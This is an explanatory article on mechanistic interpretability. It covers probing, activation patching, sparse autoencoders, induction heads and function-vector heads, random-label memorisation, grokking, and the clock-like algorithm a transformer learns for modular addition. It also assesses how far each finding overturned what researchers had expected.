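# How often interpretability findings overturn researchers' expectations about neural networks

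## What it means for a finding to overturn a prior model

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study how trained neural networks compute their outputs, and some of their expectations turn out to be wrong. For example, Anthropic's researchers guessed that their language model Claude wrote rhyming verse word by word and chose a rhyme only at the end of the line. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that they set out to show that Claude does not plan ahead, and found that it does. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) give the technical details in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

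Interpretability researchers commonly report findings that contradict their expectations. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, Asma Ghandeharioun of Google DeepMind says that many things that seem certain about these models turn out to be false on closer inspection. How often this happens is harder to establish. A prior model is what a researcher believed about how a network works before looking inside it, and the answer depends on what counts as one and on how much researchers can prove with their tools.

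### Neural networks in brief

An artificial neural network performs a long series of simple arithmetic operations. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the results and, in many designs, replaces a negative total with zero. A neuron with weights 2 and −1 that receives the numbers 3 and 4 outputs 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2. Neurons sit in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from earlier ones. The weights stay fixed after training, but the network computes new internal numbers, called activations, for each input.

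Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, needs four tokens for "Colosseum". For each token, the model keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer reads from that list and adds to it. Attention heads move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers consist of ordinary neurons and process each position separately. A final step turns the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model outputs one token, appends it to the text and runs again.

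Developers don't choose a neural network's weights by hand. Training starts from random values and adjusts them. When a language model predicts the next token of a text, an algorithm changes the weights to make the correct token slightly more likely, and this repeats over trillions of tokens. In reinforcement learning, which developers use to train many game-playing networks and as a later stage for language models, the network acts and receives a reward for the outcome, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make well-rewarded actions more frequent. Both procedures specify what the network should achieve but not how. A developer can therefore read every weight without knowing what method the network uses, and a researcher's prior model is a guess about that method.

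### Reading activations

Lincroft and colleagues divide the field's techniques into observational ones, which read activations to show what a model represents, and interventional ones, which change activations to show what it uses. A common observational tool is the probe, a small model trained to read one piece of information from a network's activations. A linear probe does this using only a weighted sum of the activations.

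Suppose a layer has three activations, a, b and c, and a researcher trains a probe on labelled sentences to tell from them whether a sentence is in the past or present tense. The probe might learn the score 2a − b − 1, which doesn't use c, with a positive score meaning past and a negative score meaning present. "She walked home" produces a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, so its score is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which is past. "She walks home" produces a = 0.25 and b = 1, so its score is 0.5 − 1 − 1 = −1.5, which is present. If the probe does equally well on sentences it wasn't trained on, the layer holds information about tense.

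If the next layer takes its input from c alone, the probe is still right every time, but tense has no effect on anything the network does. An accurate probe therefore shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They restricted one version of the training data to main verbs in the past tense so that tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from their simplest network with 82.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.4 per cent for the same network trained on an equal amount of ordinary data and 50 per cent for guessing. Much of the information came from the pretrained word representations that the networks started from. In a separate comparison, starting from random values instead cut the simplest network's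 score from about 84 per cent to 60.

The mismatch also occurs in the other direction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes vision networks trained to count objects. In the middle layers, changing the activations at the objects' positions altered the count, although probes could read the count there only weakly. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately at those positions, but changing the activations had no effect. A probe can also score well by memorising which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes how researchers check for this with control tasks, in which they give words random labels so that any success must come from memory.

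A good probe result can refute the belief that a network lacks some piece of information, but researchers need an intervention to refute a belief about how the network produces its output.

### Changing activations

Activation patching tests whether a model's output depends on certain activations by replacing them with those from another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". In a toy model with two activations, x and y, the score for "Rome" minus the score for "Paris" might equal 3x + y. The Colosseum prompt gives x = 1 and y = 1, so the difference is 4 and the output is "Rome". The Louvre prompt gives x = −1 and y = 0.5, so the difference is −2.5 and the output is "Paris". If the researcher reruns the Colosseum prompt with x set to its Louvre value, the difference becomes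 −3 + 1 = −2 and the output changes to "Paris". Replacing only y gives 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 and the output stays "Rome", so x accounts for nearly all of the difference in score between the two prompts.

The same thing works in a full-scale language model. Lincroft and colleagues took the layer 20 activations at the word "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and inserted them into a prompt about the Colosseum. This changed the output from "Rome" to "Paris". When they had converted the same activations directly into words, "France" ranked first and "Paris" third, so the conversion alone would have given a less exact idea of the activations' effect.

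Patching has limits of its own. It detects only what differs between the two prompts. Components that handle English grammar do the same work in both runs and stay invisible, and the result need not hold for other prompts. The direction of copying also matters. Copying activations from a run that shows the behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether they suffice to restore it, while copying the other way tests whether the behaviour needs them. If either of two components can do the job alone, breaking one at a time reveals neither. *Position* (2026), a review of causal claims in interpretability, adds that patching studies assume a patch does not wake some dormant parallel circuit. (A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation.)

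To ablate a component, researchers switch it off by setting its activations to zero or to their average over many inputs, then measure how much worse the network performs. Backup components can make up for some of the loss, so an important component can look minor. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which other parts of the network made up for about 70 per cent of the missing contribution.

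Steering changes a network's behaviour by adding to its activations or setting them directly. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced its internal representation of Texas with that of California, its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This is good evidence that the later steps respond to the state identified in the intermediate step. However, a steering result can mislead when the intervention is strong enough to put the network in a condition it never reaches on its own.

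Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't require researchers to choose a concept in advance. It is a second network, trained to split activations into a large number of features, with only a few active at a time, and to rebuild the original activations from them. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a feature and name it. They turned to SAEs because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things, perhaps because networks store concepts in overlapping form (the superposition hypothesis).

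Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) reconstruct a model's activations imperfectly. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, report that when researchers ran GPT-4 on activations rebuilt from a dictionary of 16 million features, it predicted text only as well as a model with a tenth of its training compute. The features also depend on the data the SAE is trained on: SAEs trained on general text mostly lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chats had one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, therefore classes SAE features as candidates until an intervention confirms them. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) supports this caution with a test in which researchers split a probe for true and false statements into SAE features, then switched off selected ones. Switching off features chosen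 for both their activity and their match to the probe's weights changed the model's behaviour in 17.6 per cent of cases, nearly three times as often as switching off features chosen for their match alone.

### Grades of overturning

A finding can contradict an expectation in several ways, and some count more than others against the people who held it. The clearest is a missed prediction, in which the finding contradicts a recorded prediction, meaning an expectation that someone wrote down, ideally with a probability, before anyone knew the result. A recorded prediction that the finding bears out is a confirmed prediction. The written record matters because people misremember what they expected. The probability matters because an 80 per cent prediction ought to fail one time in five, so it takes many predictions to show whether the forecaster's prior model was any good.

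A reversed claim is a published conclusion that later work contradicted. Researchers had already looked inside the network but misread what they saw. Conclusions drawn from probes are especially prone to this kind of error. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) removed properties such as part of speech from the activations of BERT, an early language model from Google, and measured how much worse it became at predicting words. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the model relied on it for that task.

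Sometimes nobody stated the belief, but the field's methods or writing show that researchers acted on it. A finding that contradicts such a belief counts as a failed assumption. Ravichander and colleagues describe a growing body of work that used probes to pinpoint the information models rely on, and their past-tense experiment undercut the assumption behind that practice. This grade is difficult to assign because someone has to reconstruct the belief afterwards and can easily credit the field with a cruder view than its members held.

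An unforeseen mechanism is one that nobody had proposed and that contradicted no stated belief. It is the mildest grade of overturning, because failing to imagine something is a less serious mistake than being wrong about it.

Placing a case among these grades requires knowing what researchers expected, where they recorded that expectation, what they found, and how later work affected the finding. The record of the expectation is often the difficult part. For example, Anthropic published its guess about rhymes together with the result that refuted it, so readers must rely on the team's recollection. A team has little reason to invent a wrong guess, although a surprising result attracts more attention than an expected one.

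### Curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors

These questions have different answers for two families of neurons in InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) took their examples in *Zoom In* from this network, drawing on thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons. In its early layers they found curve detectors, neurons that respond to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each responds most strongly to a different orientation, and together they cover the full circle. The researchers tested them with artificial curves and rotated photographs. They also set the weights of a curve-detecting circuit by hand, based on their understanding of the algorithm, and the result behaved much like the original.

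Olah and colleagues called curve detectors the kind of feature one might guess in advance. Neuroscientists had already found cells that detect curves in the visual cortex of animals, and it is easy to see how a network could build curves from the edges that earlier layers detect. But Olah and colleagues said this after the discovery, so it was not a confirmed prediction. Many researchers doubted that individual neurons tracked anything meaningful, and Olah and colleagues themselves had expected "something quite messy" when they began examining the connections between neurons. Curve detectors therefore fitted what neuroscience suggested but went against the common picture of a network as a black box.

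High-low frequency detectors had no such precedent. Fifteen neurons in one early layer of InceptionV1 respond when fine, busy texture fills one side of their field of view and a smooth, coarse pattern fills the other. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) calls them a feature the researchers would not have expected. The weights show that all fifteen draw mainly on the same two clusters of earlier neurons, one sensitive to fine texture and one to coarse, and combine them in different spatial arrangements. The detectors help the network find the edges of objects, since a sharp object often stands against a blurred background. Of the twenty neurons in the next layer most strongly connected to them, eight help detect boundaries. The detectors were an unforeseen mechanism, but nobody had claimed that networks lack such neurons, and they looked simple once explained.

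The 2021 article had already documented similar neurons in three other image networks, AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, at roughly the same relative depth. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) strengthened the finding in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, which reported something close to these neurons in animals. They recorded neurons in mice viewing 5,100 natural images, trained a network to predict the responses, used it to design images that should excite particular neurons, and showed those images to the same mice. Many neurons responded to a fixed, coarser pattern in one part of their field of view and to finer texture in the other. Ding and colleagues note the close parallel with the artificial detectors, though the mouse neurons also tolerate shifts of the finer texture. If neuroscientists had described these cells before 2020, high-low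 frequency detectors might have seemed as easy to guess as curve detectors.

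## Induction heads and learning from the prompt

Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a capable model continues with "Cairo", although no instruction mentions capitals and its weights don't change. Researchers call this in-context learning, which attracted wide attention in 2020, when OpenAI presented GPT-3. In 2022 a team at Anthropic suggested that one simple kind of attention head, the induction head, might account for most in-context learning. Later work confirmed that induction heads copy text from the prompt, but found that other heads matter more when a model learns a task from examples.

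### What researchers expected

In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 team measured in-context learning by few-shot accuracy, which is how often the model gets the next problem right after being given a few solved examples. The same year, Jared Kaplan and colleagues used a broader measure based on the loss, the quantity that training reduces. The loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 nats and a probability of 0.25 gives 1.39. Tokens late in a text tend to have a lower loss because the model has more context to draw on, so the size of this drop measures how much the model gains from context.

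How models learned from the prompt was largely a matter of speculation. Some safety researchers suggested mesa-optimisation, in which a model learns an optimisation algorithm and runs it while processing a prompt. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) write that one might "naively" expect the ability to improve gradually during training and with model size, as most things in machine learning do. Kaplan's scaling laws encouraged that view, since they describe how loss falls smoothly as models and training data grow. But researchers already knew of exceptions. Skill at arithmetic appeared abruptly in the GPT-3 family as model size increased, and small networks trained on modular addition could jump from guessing to perfect answers.

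Olsson and colleagues stated the expectation of gradual improvement only when they reported the result that contradicted it, and they do not mention recording a prediction beforehand. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues had written in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (December 2021) that induction heads appeared to be a central driver of in-context learning in language models of all sizes. However, they had already seen such heads in large models, so this was not a prediction recorded beforehand either.

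### How an induction head works

An attention head computes a query for the current position and a key for each position it can attend to. The better a key matches the query, the more the head copies from that position. Elhage and colleagues worked out what this does in a transformer with two attention layers and no MLP layers.

When a model has to predict the next token after A B C A, a previous-token head in the first layer copies the identity of each token into the position after it. The position of B then carries the label "A came before", the position of C carries "B came before", and the position of the second A carries "C came before". In the second layer, the induction head computes a query from the current token, A, that matches the label "A came before". Only the position of B has that label, so the head attends to B and raises its score as the next token, which is the right prediction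 if the text is repeating itself.

The circuit needs two layers because a head can compare only what is stored at two positions. In the first layer, B's position holds only B and its place in the sequence. A first-layer head can't select B for having followed A, because another head must first write that information to B's position.

One-layer models copy too, but more crudely. Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads in their one-layer model mostly copied tokens, using statistics learned in training to copy each token to places where it was likely to fit. These heads made characteristic mistakes. A head that raises the scores of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the score of "keep … in bay". An induction head doesn't depend on which words usually go together. When the researchers gave their two-layer model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times,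 the induction heads still attended to the earlier copy of the token that would come next.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested the account in other two-layer models and published the results as a comment on Olsson and colleagues' paper. He replaced the heads' attention with idealised versions and measured how much of each head's effect on the loss remained. An exact previous-token rule preserved 99 per cent of the previous-token head's effect. For the induction head, attending to exact matches preserved about 65 per cent, and matching two preceding tokens as well as one raised this to about 75 per cent. The exact-match description therefore leaves out part of what the induction head does. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) offers a possible reason. It proves that the same two-layer circuit can spread its attention over partial matches and blend their predictions, and that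 it follows the exact-match rule only when its attention weights are large.

The induction head was an unforeseen mechanism, since it contradicted no stated belief about how transformers copy.

### The abrupt change early in training

Olsson and colleagues then asked how much of in-context learning this circuit explains. They studied 34 transformers at many points during training. Some had one to six layers, with or without MLPs, and the full-scale models ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. For each model they computed an in-context learning score, the average loss on the 50th token of a text minus the average loss on the 500th.

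In models with more than one layer, the score rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, since e^0.4 ≈ 1.5. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the overall loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models had no induction heads, no bump and little in-context learning.

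The changes in individual predictions also looked like copying. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models became much better at finishing "The Dursleys" after it had appeared once. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

Induction heads and the abrupt change might coincide because they share a cause, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. They let each head mix a token's key with the key of the token before it, which gives a single layer the information that a previous-token head would otherwise supply. If induction heads caused the abrupt change, one-layer models should now show it, and they did. Two-layer models showed it earlier than they had before the modification. This is the closest the study comes to a confirmed prediction, although the prediction and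 the result appeared in the same paper.

Ablation gave the strongest evidence. In small models without MLP layers, switching off the induction heads removed almost all of the in-context learning that the score measures. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models, so they relied on examples. In the 13-billion-parameter model, some heads that copied random sequences also did more abstract work. One attended to the matching words in another language during translation. Another sorted lines such as "April fish" and "grey bird" by type, putting about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines of the correct type. They also argued that the known mechanism could plausibly extend to such abstract matching, and that measurements changed little between small and large models.

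Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence that induction heads perform most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but only medium and correlational for large ones. They had about 15 training snapshots of each full-scale model, compared with 200 of each small one, which made it harder to show that events in training coincided. They also suggested a rival explanation, that models may learn to combine heads across layers in general at the point when induction heads form, and that induction heads are only one of several mechanisms that result.

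"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reported an unexplained finding that now looks important. After the abrupt change during training, a two-layer model had about the same in-context learning score as the 13-billion-parameter model. Large models gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens of a text, which the score doesn't measure. The score is unlikely to track skill at learning new tasks, since a tiny model can match a large one on it.

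The abruptness is at most a weak example of a failed assumption. Many researchers plausibly expected otherwise, but the evidence that they did is one sentence written afterwards, and some sudden changes were already known.

### Function-vector heads

Roee Hendel and colleagues (2023) and Eric Todd and colleagues (2024) separately described a different mechanism for in-context learning. Certain attention heads carry a compact representation of the task that the examples demonstrate, such as giving the opposite of a word. When researchers extract this representation, called a function vector, and add it to the model's activations on a prompt without examples, the model still performs the task. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports that adding a function vector for one abstract pattern raised the accuracy of Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model, from 1 per cent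 to 86 per cent without any examples. With random vectors of the same size, accuracy was 0.5 per cent.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They identified induction heads by their attention on repeated random tokens. To identify function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the correct answer recovered.

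Induction heads and function-vector heads were mostly separate. In seven of the 12 models, the top 2 per cent of heads by induction score and the top 2 per cent by function-vector score did not overlap, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15 per cent. But the two scores were correlated. In most models, a typical top function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90 to 95 per cent of all heads. Ablating induction heads therefore also removes some function-vector heads, and an experimenter could wrongly attribute the effect of removing those heads to the loss of induction.

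Yin and Steinhardt tried to separate the effects of the two kinds of head. When they ablated induction heads, they spared any head in the top 2 per cent by function-vector score, and when they ablated function-vector heads, they spared the top 2 per cent by induction score. In a model with 1,024 heads, that means sparing about 20 each time. They ablated between 1 and 20 per cent of heads by replacing their outputs with average values, and tested the models on 19 tasks, using prompts with ten solved examples.

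Without exclusion, removing induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did. With exclusion, removing induction heads from models of more than a billion parameters had about as little effect as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially, and the gap between the effects of removing the two kinds of head widened as models grew. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two effects were about the same.

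Excluding heads that do both jobs leaves open whether induction contributes anything in those heads. But the exclusion applies equally to induction heads and function-vector heads, and only the function-vector heads remain important after it.

In models with more than 345 million parameters, however, removing induction heads reduced the loss-based score more than removing function-vector heads, although the difference shrank as the models got larger. Yin and Steinhardt concluded that the choice of measure explained most of their disagreement with earlier work. Olsson and colleagues had recognised both ways of measuring in-context learning. They chose the loss because it was more general, and assumed that it correlates with task performance.

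Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the ablations in three newly trained models with a reference size of 3 billion parameters. One was an ordinary transformer, another started shallow and gained copies of its own layers during training, and the third applied a block of layers twice. In all three, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, but removing induction heads reduced the loss-based score more. Removing induction heads did more damage further into the text, as expected of a mechanism that copies from earlier text. The two unusual models relied more on induction heads than the ordinary one did, so how much these heads matter depends partly on the architecture.

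The category of function-vector heads may need dividing. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) examined heads chosen because they respond to the answers in the examples, and found that some of them make the correct prediction less likely in three models from the open Pythia family.

### Whether induction heads are a stepping stone

Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads through the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which then declined. No head changed from a function-vector head to an induction head. Few-shot accuracy started to rise when induction heads appeared and kept rising afterwards.

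To explain this, Yin and Steinhardt conjectured that induction heads are an early version of function-vector heads, and that models replace the early version once they learn something better. Induction heads would then still be important during training, even if a finished model hardly needs them for few-shot tasks. Yin and Steinhardt noted that this doesn't explain why some function-vector heads never had high induction scores, and suggested testing the conjecture by removing induction heads during training.

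In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) ran a closely related experiment in which they removed the reward for copying. They trained a billion-parameter model without counting a token towards the loss if it completed a pair of tokens that had occurred earlier in the text. In "the cat sat and the cat", the second "cat" would not count. This excluded 31.7 per cent of all tokens. After 5,000 steps, the model repeated random sequences with 13.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 93.7 per cent for an ordinary model. A third model, for which the researchers excluded the same number of tokens at random, scored 93.5 per cent, so the drop was not caused by counting fewer tokens.

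The abrupt change disappeared in the altered model, where only one of 128 heads ever put more than 80 per cent of its attention where an induction head should, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. But the altered model still learned from examples. On 34 tasks that require a new answer instead of a copied one, it scored 19.5 per cent on average, and the ordinary model scored 20.6 per cent. When the researchers kept the correct answer out of the examples, the altered model did better, scoring 22.1 per cent against 15.1. Both models acquired the skill at about the same time.

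Copying had inflated some of the ordinary model's results. On three tasks that involve whole sentences, its score fell from 39.2 to 4.7 per cent when the examples could no longer include the correct answer.

This is good evidence that few-shot learning doesn't require the sudden arrival of many strong induction heads. Weak ones may still contribute, since some of the attention pattern remained. The scores are low. The main comparison uses only one training run of each kind, although two further runs and a larger model showed similar trends.

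Şahin and colleagues also recalculated the loss-based score using only tokens that copying could not predict, and the ordinary model then showed no sudden improvement. The bump that Olsson and colleagues found seems to mark the point where models learn to copy, not where they learn to learn from examples. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) provides separate evidence of a link between induction heads and copying. Models with a built-in copying component formed four induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models.

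### Heads that copy whole words

Even copying turned out to involve more than the original circuit. Tokens often split words arbitrarily, and a translation rarely has the same number of tokens as the original, so Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, looked for heads that copy whole words. They used activation patching on multi-token words such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". If patching in a head's output just before the word makes "ax" more likely two tokens later, the head is probably carrying the whole word.

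Researchers found what they called concept induction heads in four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. These heads had little overlap with the token heads, which copy single tokens. In Llama-2-7B, ablating the concept heads damaged translation and the production of synonyms and antonyms, but not word-for-word copying. Ablating the token heads stopped the model from copying nonsense, but it could still translate. Without its top 32 token heads, the model paraphrased sentences that it should have repeated exactly. After the same ablation, Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. The separation between the two kinds of heads was less clear in Pythia.

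This helps to explain the translating head that Olsson and colleagues found. It attended to the right places but scored only 0.20 on their copying test, compared with 0.89 for a head that copied literally. They counted it as an induction head and took it as a sign that one mechanism handled both literal copying and translation. Feucht and colleagues' results suggest that models mostly use different heads for the two tasks, although some heads do both.

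### How much of the claim was reversed

Induction heads remain essential for some kinds of in-context learning. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ablating all of them reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to guessing on artificial token sequences, and severely impaired a 3-billion-parameter model. Ablating the same number of other heads had little effect. But these sequences contain no familiar words or tasks, so they favour copying. Even on copying tests, models rely on more than attention heads. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found that, in small open models, switching off the MLP layer beside the strongest induction head did at least as much damage as switching off the head.

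The broad hypothesis is best classed as partly reversed. It holds in small attention-only models, as measured by the score Olsson and colleagues used, but later ablations contradict it for few-shot tasks in larger models. Olsson and colleagues are only partly to blame, because they wrote that induction heads "might" be the main mechanism and called their evidence preliminary and indirect. Other researchers dropped the qualification, and by 2025 Yin and Steinhardt described induction heads as widely considered the primary driver of in-context learning.

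*In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) still cites Olsson and colleagues for the stronger claim that induction heads are the primary mechanism of in-context learning. It also cites an ablation study by Joy Crosbie and Ekaterina Shutova as corroboration, although Yin and Steinhardt had already argued that the study's result could come from heads that also carry function vectors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, makes a narrower claim, describing the evidence as causal only for the small attention-only model.

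## Memorised answers, learned algorithms and stored facts

A network can answer correctly because it memorised the answer in training or because it learned a rule that also works on new inputs. Researchers call success on new inputs generalisation and measure it with examples the network never saw in training. Later evidence has gone against three common beliefs: that networks generalise because they lack the capacity to memorise, that a network trained long past perfect accuracy on its training examples has only memorised them, and that memorised items are stored in one place where researchers can find them.

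### Fitting random labels

Classical learning theory explains generalisation by a model's limits. If a model gets its training examples right but is too limited to memorise them, it must have found a pattern, which should also hold for new examples. Neural networks fit this explanation badly because they often have far more weights than training examples. Theorists knew that such networks could represent almost any function, but training might never reach most of those functions. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a "tempting hope" that natural data and the training algorithm would together stop a network from fitting random labels. Another explanation was regularisation, which discourages complicated solutions. Weight decay, for example, shrinks the weights slightly at every training step.

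In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced the labels in CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with random ones. The labels then had no connection to the pictures, and the researchers' intuition was that training would fail or slow down substantially. To their surprise, it hardly changed. A small version of the Inception image network reached 100 per cent accuracy on the random training labels, as it did on the true ones. On test images it scored 9.78 per cent after training on random labels, no better than guessing, and 85.75 per cent after training on true ones. On ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 categories, a bigger Inception network learned 95.2 per cent of about a million random labels, although the researchers had not adjusted any training settings.

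Regularisation couldn't explain the difference either. The small network scored 85.75 per cent without it, and adding weight decay and random cropping raised the score only to 89.05 per cent. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labelling of n examples of d numbers each. CIFAR10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so 103,072 weights would be enough, and the small Inception network had 16 times as many.

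This undermined the usual theoretical guarantees. One standard measure, Rademacher complexity, is how closely the best model of a given type can match random labels of +1 and −1. A score near 0 guarantees good generalisation, but networks that can fit any random labels score about 1, which guarantees nothing. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that effectively simple networks should have made many errors on the random training labels, but these networks made almost none.

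In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) agreed that capacity could not explain generalisation, but found that networks treat real data and noise differently. They trained a network from 100 different starting points, each time for a single pass through the data. With real images, it got some examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time, which suggests that the easy ones share patterns. With random noise in place of the images, success rates varied between examples only about as much as chance would produce. When the researchers randomised only some of the labels, accuracy on held-out examples peaked before the network had fitted its training set, because it learned the general patterns before it memorised the false labels.

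Arpit and colleagues also found that regularisation played a larger role. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, made it harder for networks to fit random labels but did not lower their accuracy on real data.

Both studies relied mainly on accuracy and the course of training, so they are behavioural background to the interpretability findings. The belief that limited capacity explains generalisation is a failed assumption. It was part of the theory researchers used, so the evidence that they held it doesn't depend on one team's recollection. Researchers haven't settled on a replacement. Zhang and colleagues republished their paper in 2021 with "(Still)" added to the title, and Zhang's answer for 2024 was "Kind of yes and no," as quoted in MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why*.

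### Grokking

Engineers typically stop training when a network's performance on held-out examples starts to worsen, because further training seems only to strengthen memorisation. Researchers at OpenAI found an exception by accident while training small transformers to do arithmetic. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?*, a team member went on vacation and forgot to stop a run, and the network became accurate on problems outside its training data. MIT Technology Review reports that Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards left some experiments running for days instead of hours.

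In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) studied the effect systematically using modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, so that 11 + 2 = 1 modulo 12. The network received each number as an unrelated symbol, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4. In their main example, they trained a two-layer transformer on half of all possible equations for division modulo 97. It was almost perfect on those equations within 1,000 training steps. On the other half, it showed very little sign of generalising until step 100,000 and took almost a million steps to become nearly perfect. The researchers named this delayed generalisation grokking.

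Grokking depends on the size of the training set and the operation being learned. Power and colleagues found that with larger training sets, accuracy on held-out equations lagged less behind accuracy on training equations. On one task, when the network trained on about 25 to 30 per cent of the equations, removing another 1 per cent lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. On some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network never generalised within the available training time, even when it trained on 95 per cent of the equations.

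Another guess about grokking proved wrong soon afterwards. Some researchers attributed the effect to the transformer architecture until others observed it in different networks, according to *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025). Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking on tasks involving images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression, which doesn't use a neural network.

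### Addition modulo 113

Grokking showed that the networks had learned something general, but not what it was. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network memorised these pairs quickly and generalised after about 10,000 passes through the data. The researchers then worked out its algorithm from the weights and activations.

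The network turns addition into rotation. The idea is easiest to follow on an ordinary clock, where each hour is 30°. To add 7 and 8, the network represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle. The angle x for 7 is 210°, with a cosine of −0.87 and a sine of −0.5. The angle y for 8 is 240°, with a cosine of −0.5 and a sine of −0.87. Two trigonometric identities then give the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

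cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y = 0.43 − 0.43 = 0

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y = 0.25 + 0.75 = 1

These values belong to an angle of 90°, or 3 o'clock, which matches 7 + 8 = 3 modulo 12. The network computes the score cos(x + y − z) for each possible answer, with angle z, rather than reading the angle directly. The correct answer, 3, scores 1. Its neighbours, 2 and 4, each score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

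With 113 numbers on one clock, the correct answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, a margin of only 0.002. The network widens the margin by combining several clocks whose hands move at different speeds. On clock k, adding 1 turns the hand by k/113 of a full circle. The main network used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five clocks count equally, the correct answer scores 5, and an answer one too high scores 0.71 − 0.37 − 0.65 − 0.69 − 0.97, or about −2.

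Nanda and colleagues tested this account by ablation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss significantly, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70 per cent. They also removed from the MLP activations the ten directions that carry the cosines and sines of the five frequencies. The loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

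They then used the algorithm to look back at earlier stages of training, with two measures:

- Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the output. It falls as the trigonometric algorithm improves.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when the five frequencies are removed. It stays low while the network relies on memorised answers and rises as the network comes to rely on the algorithm.

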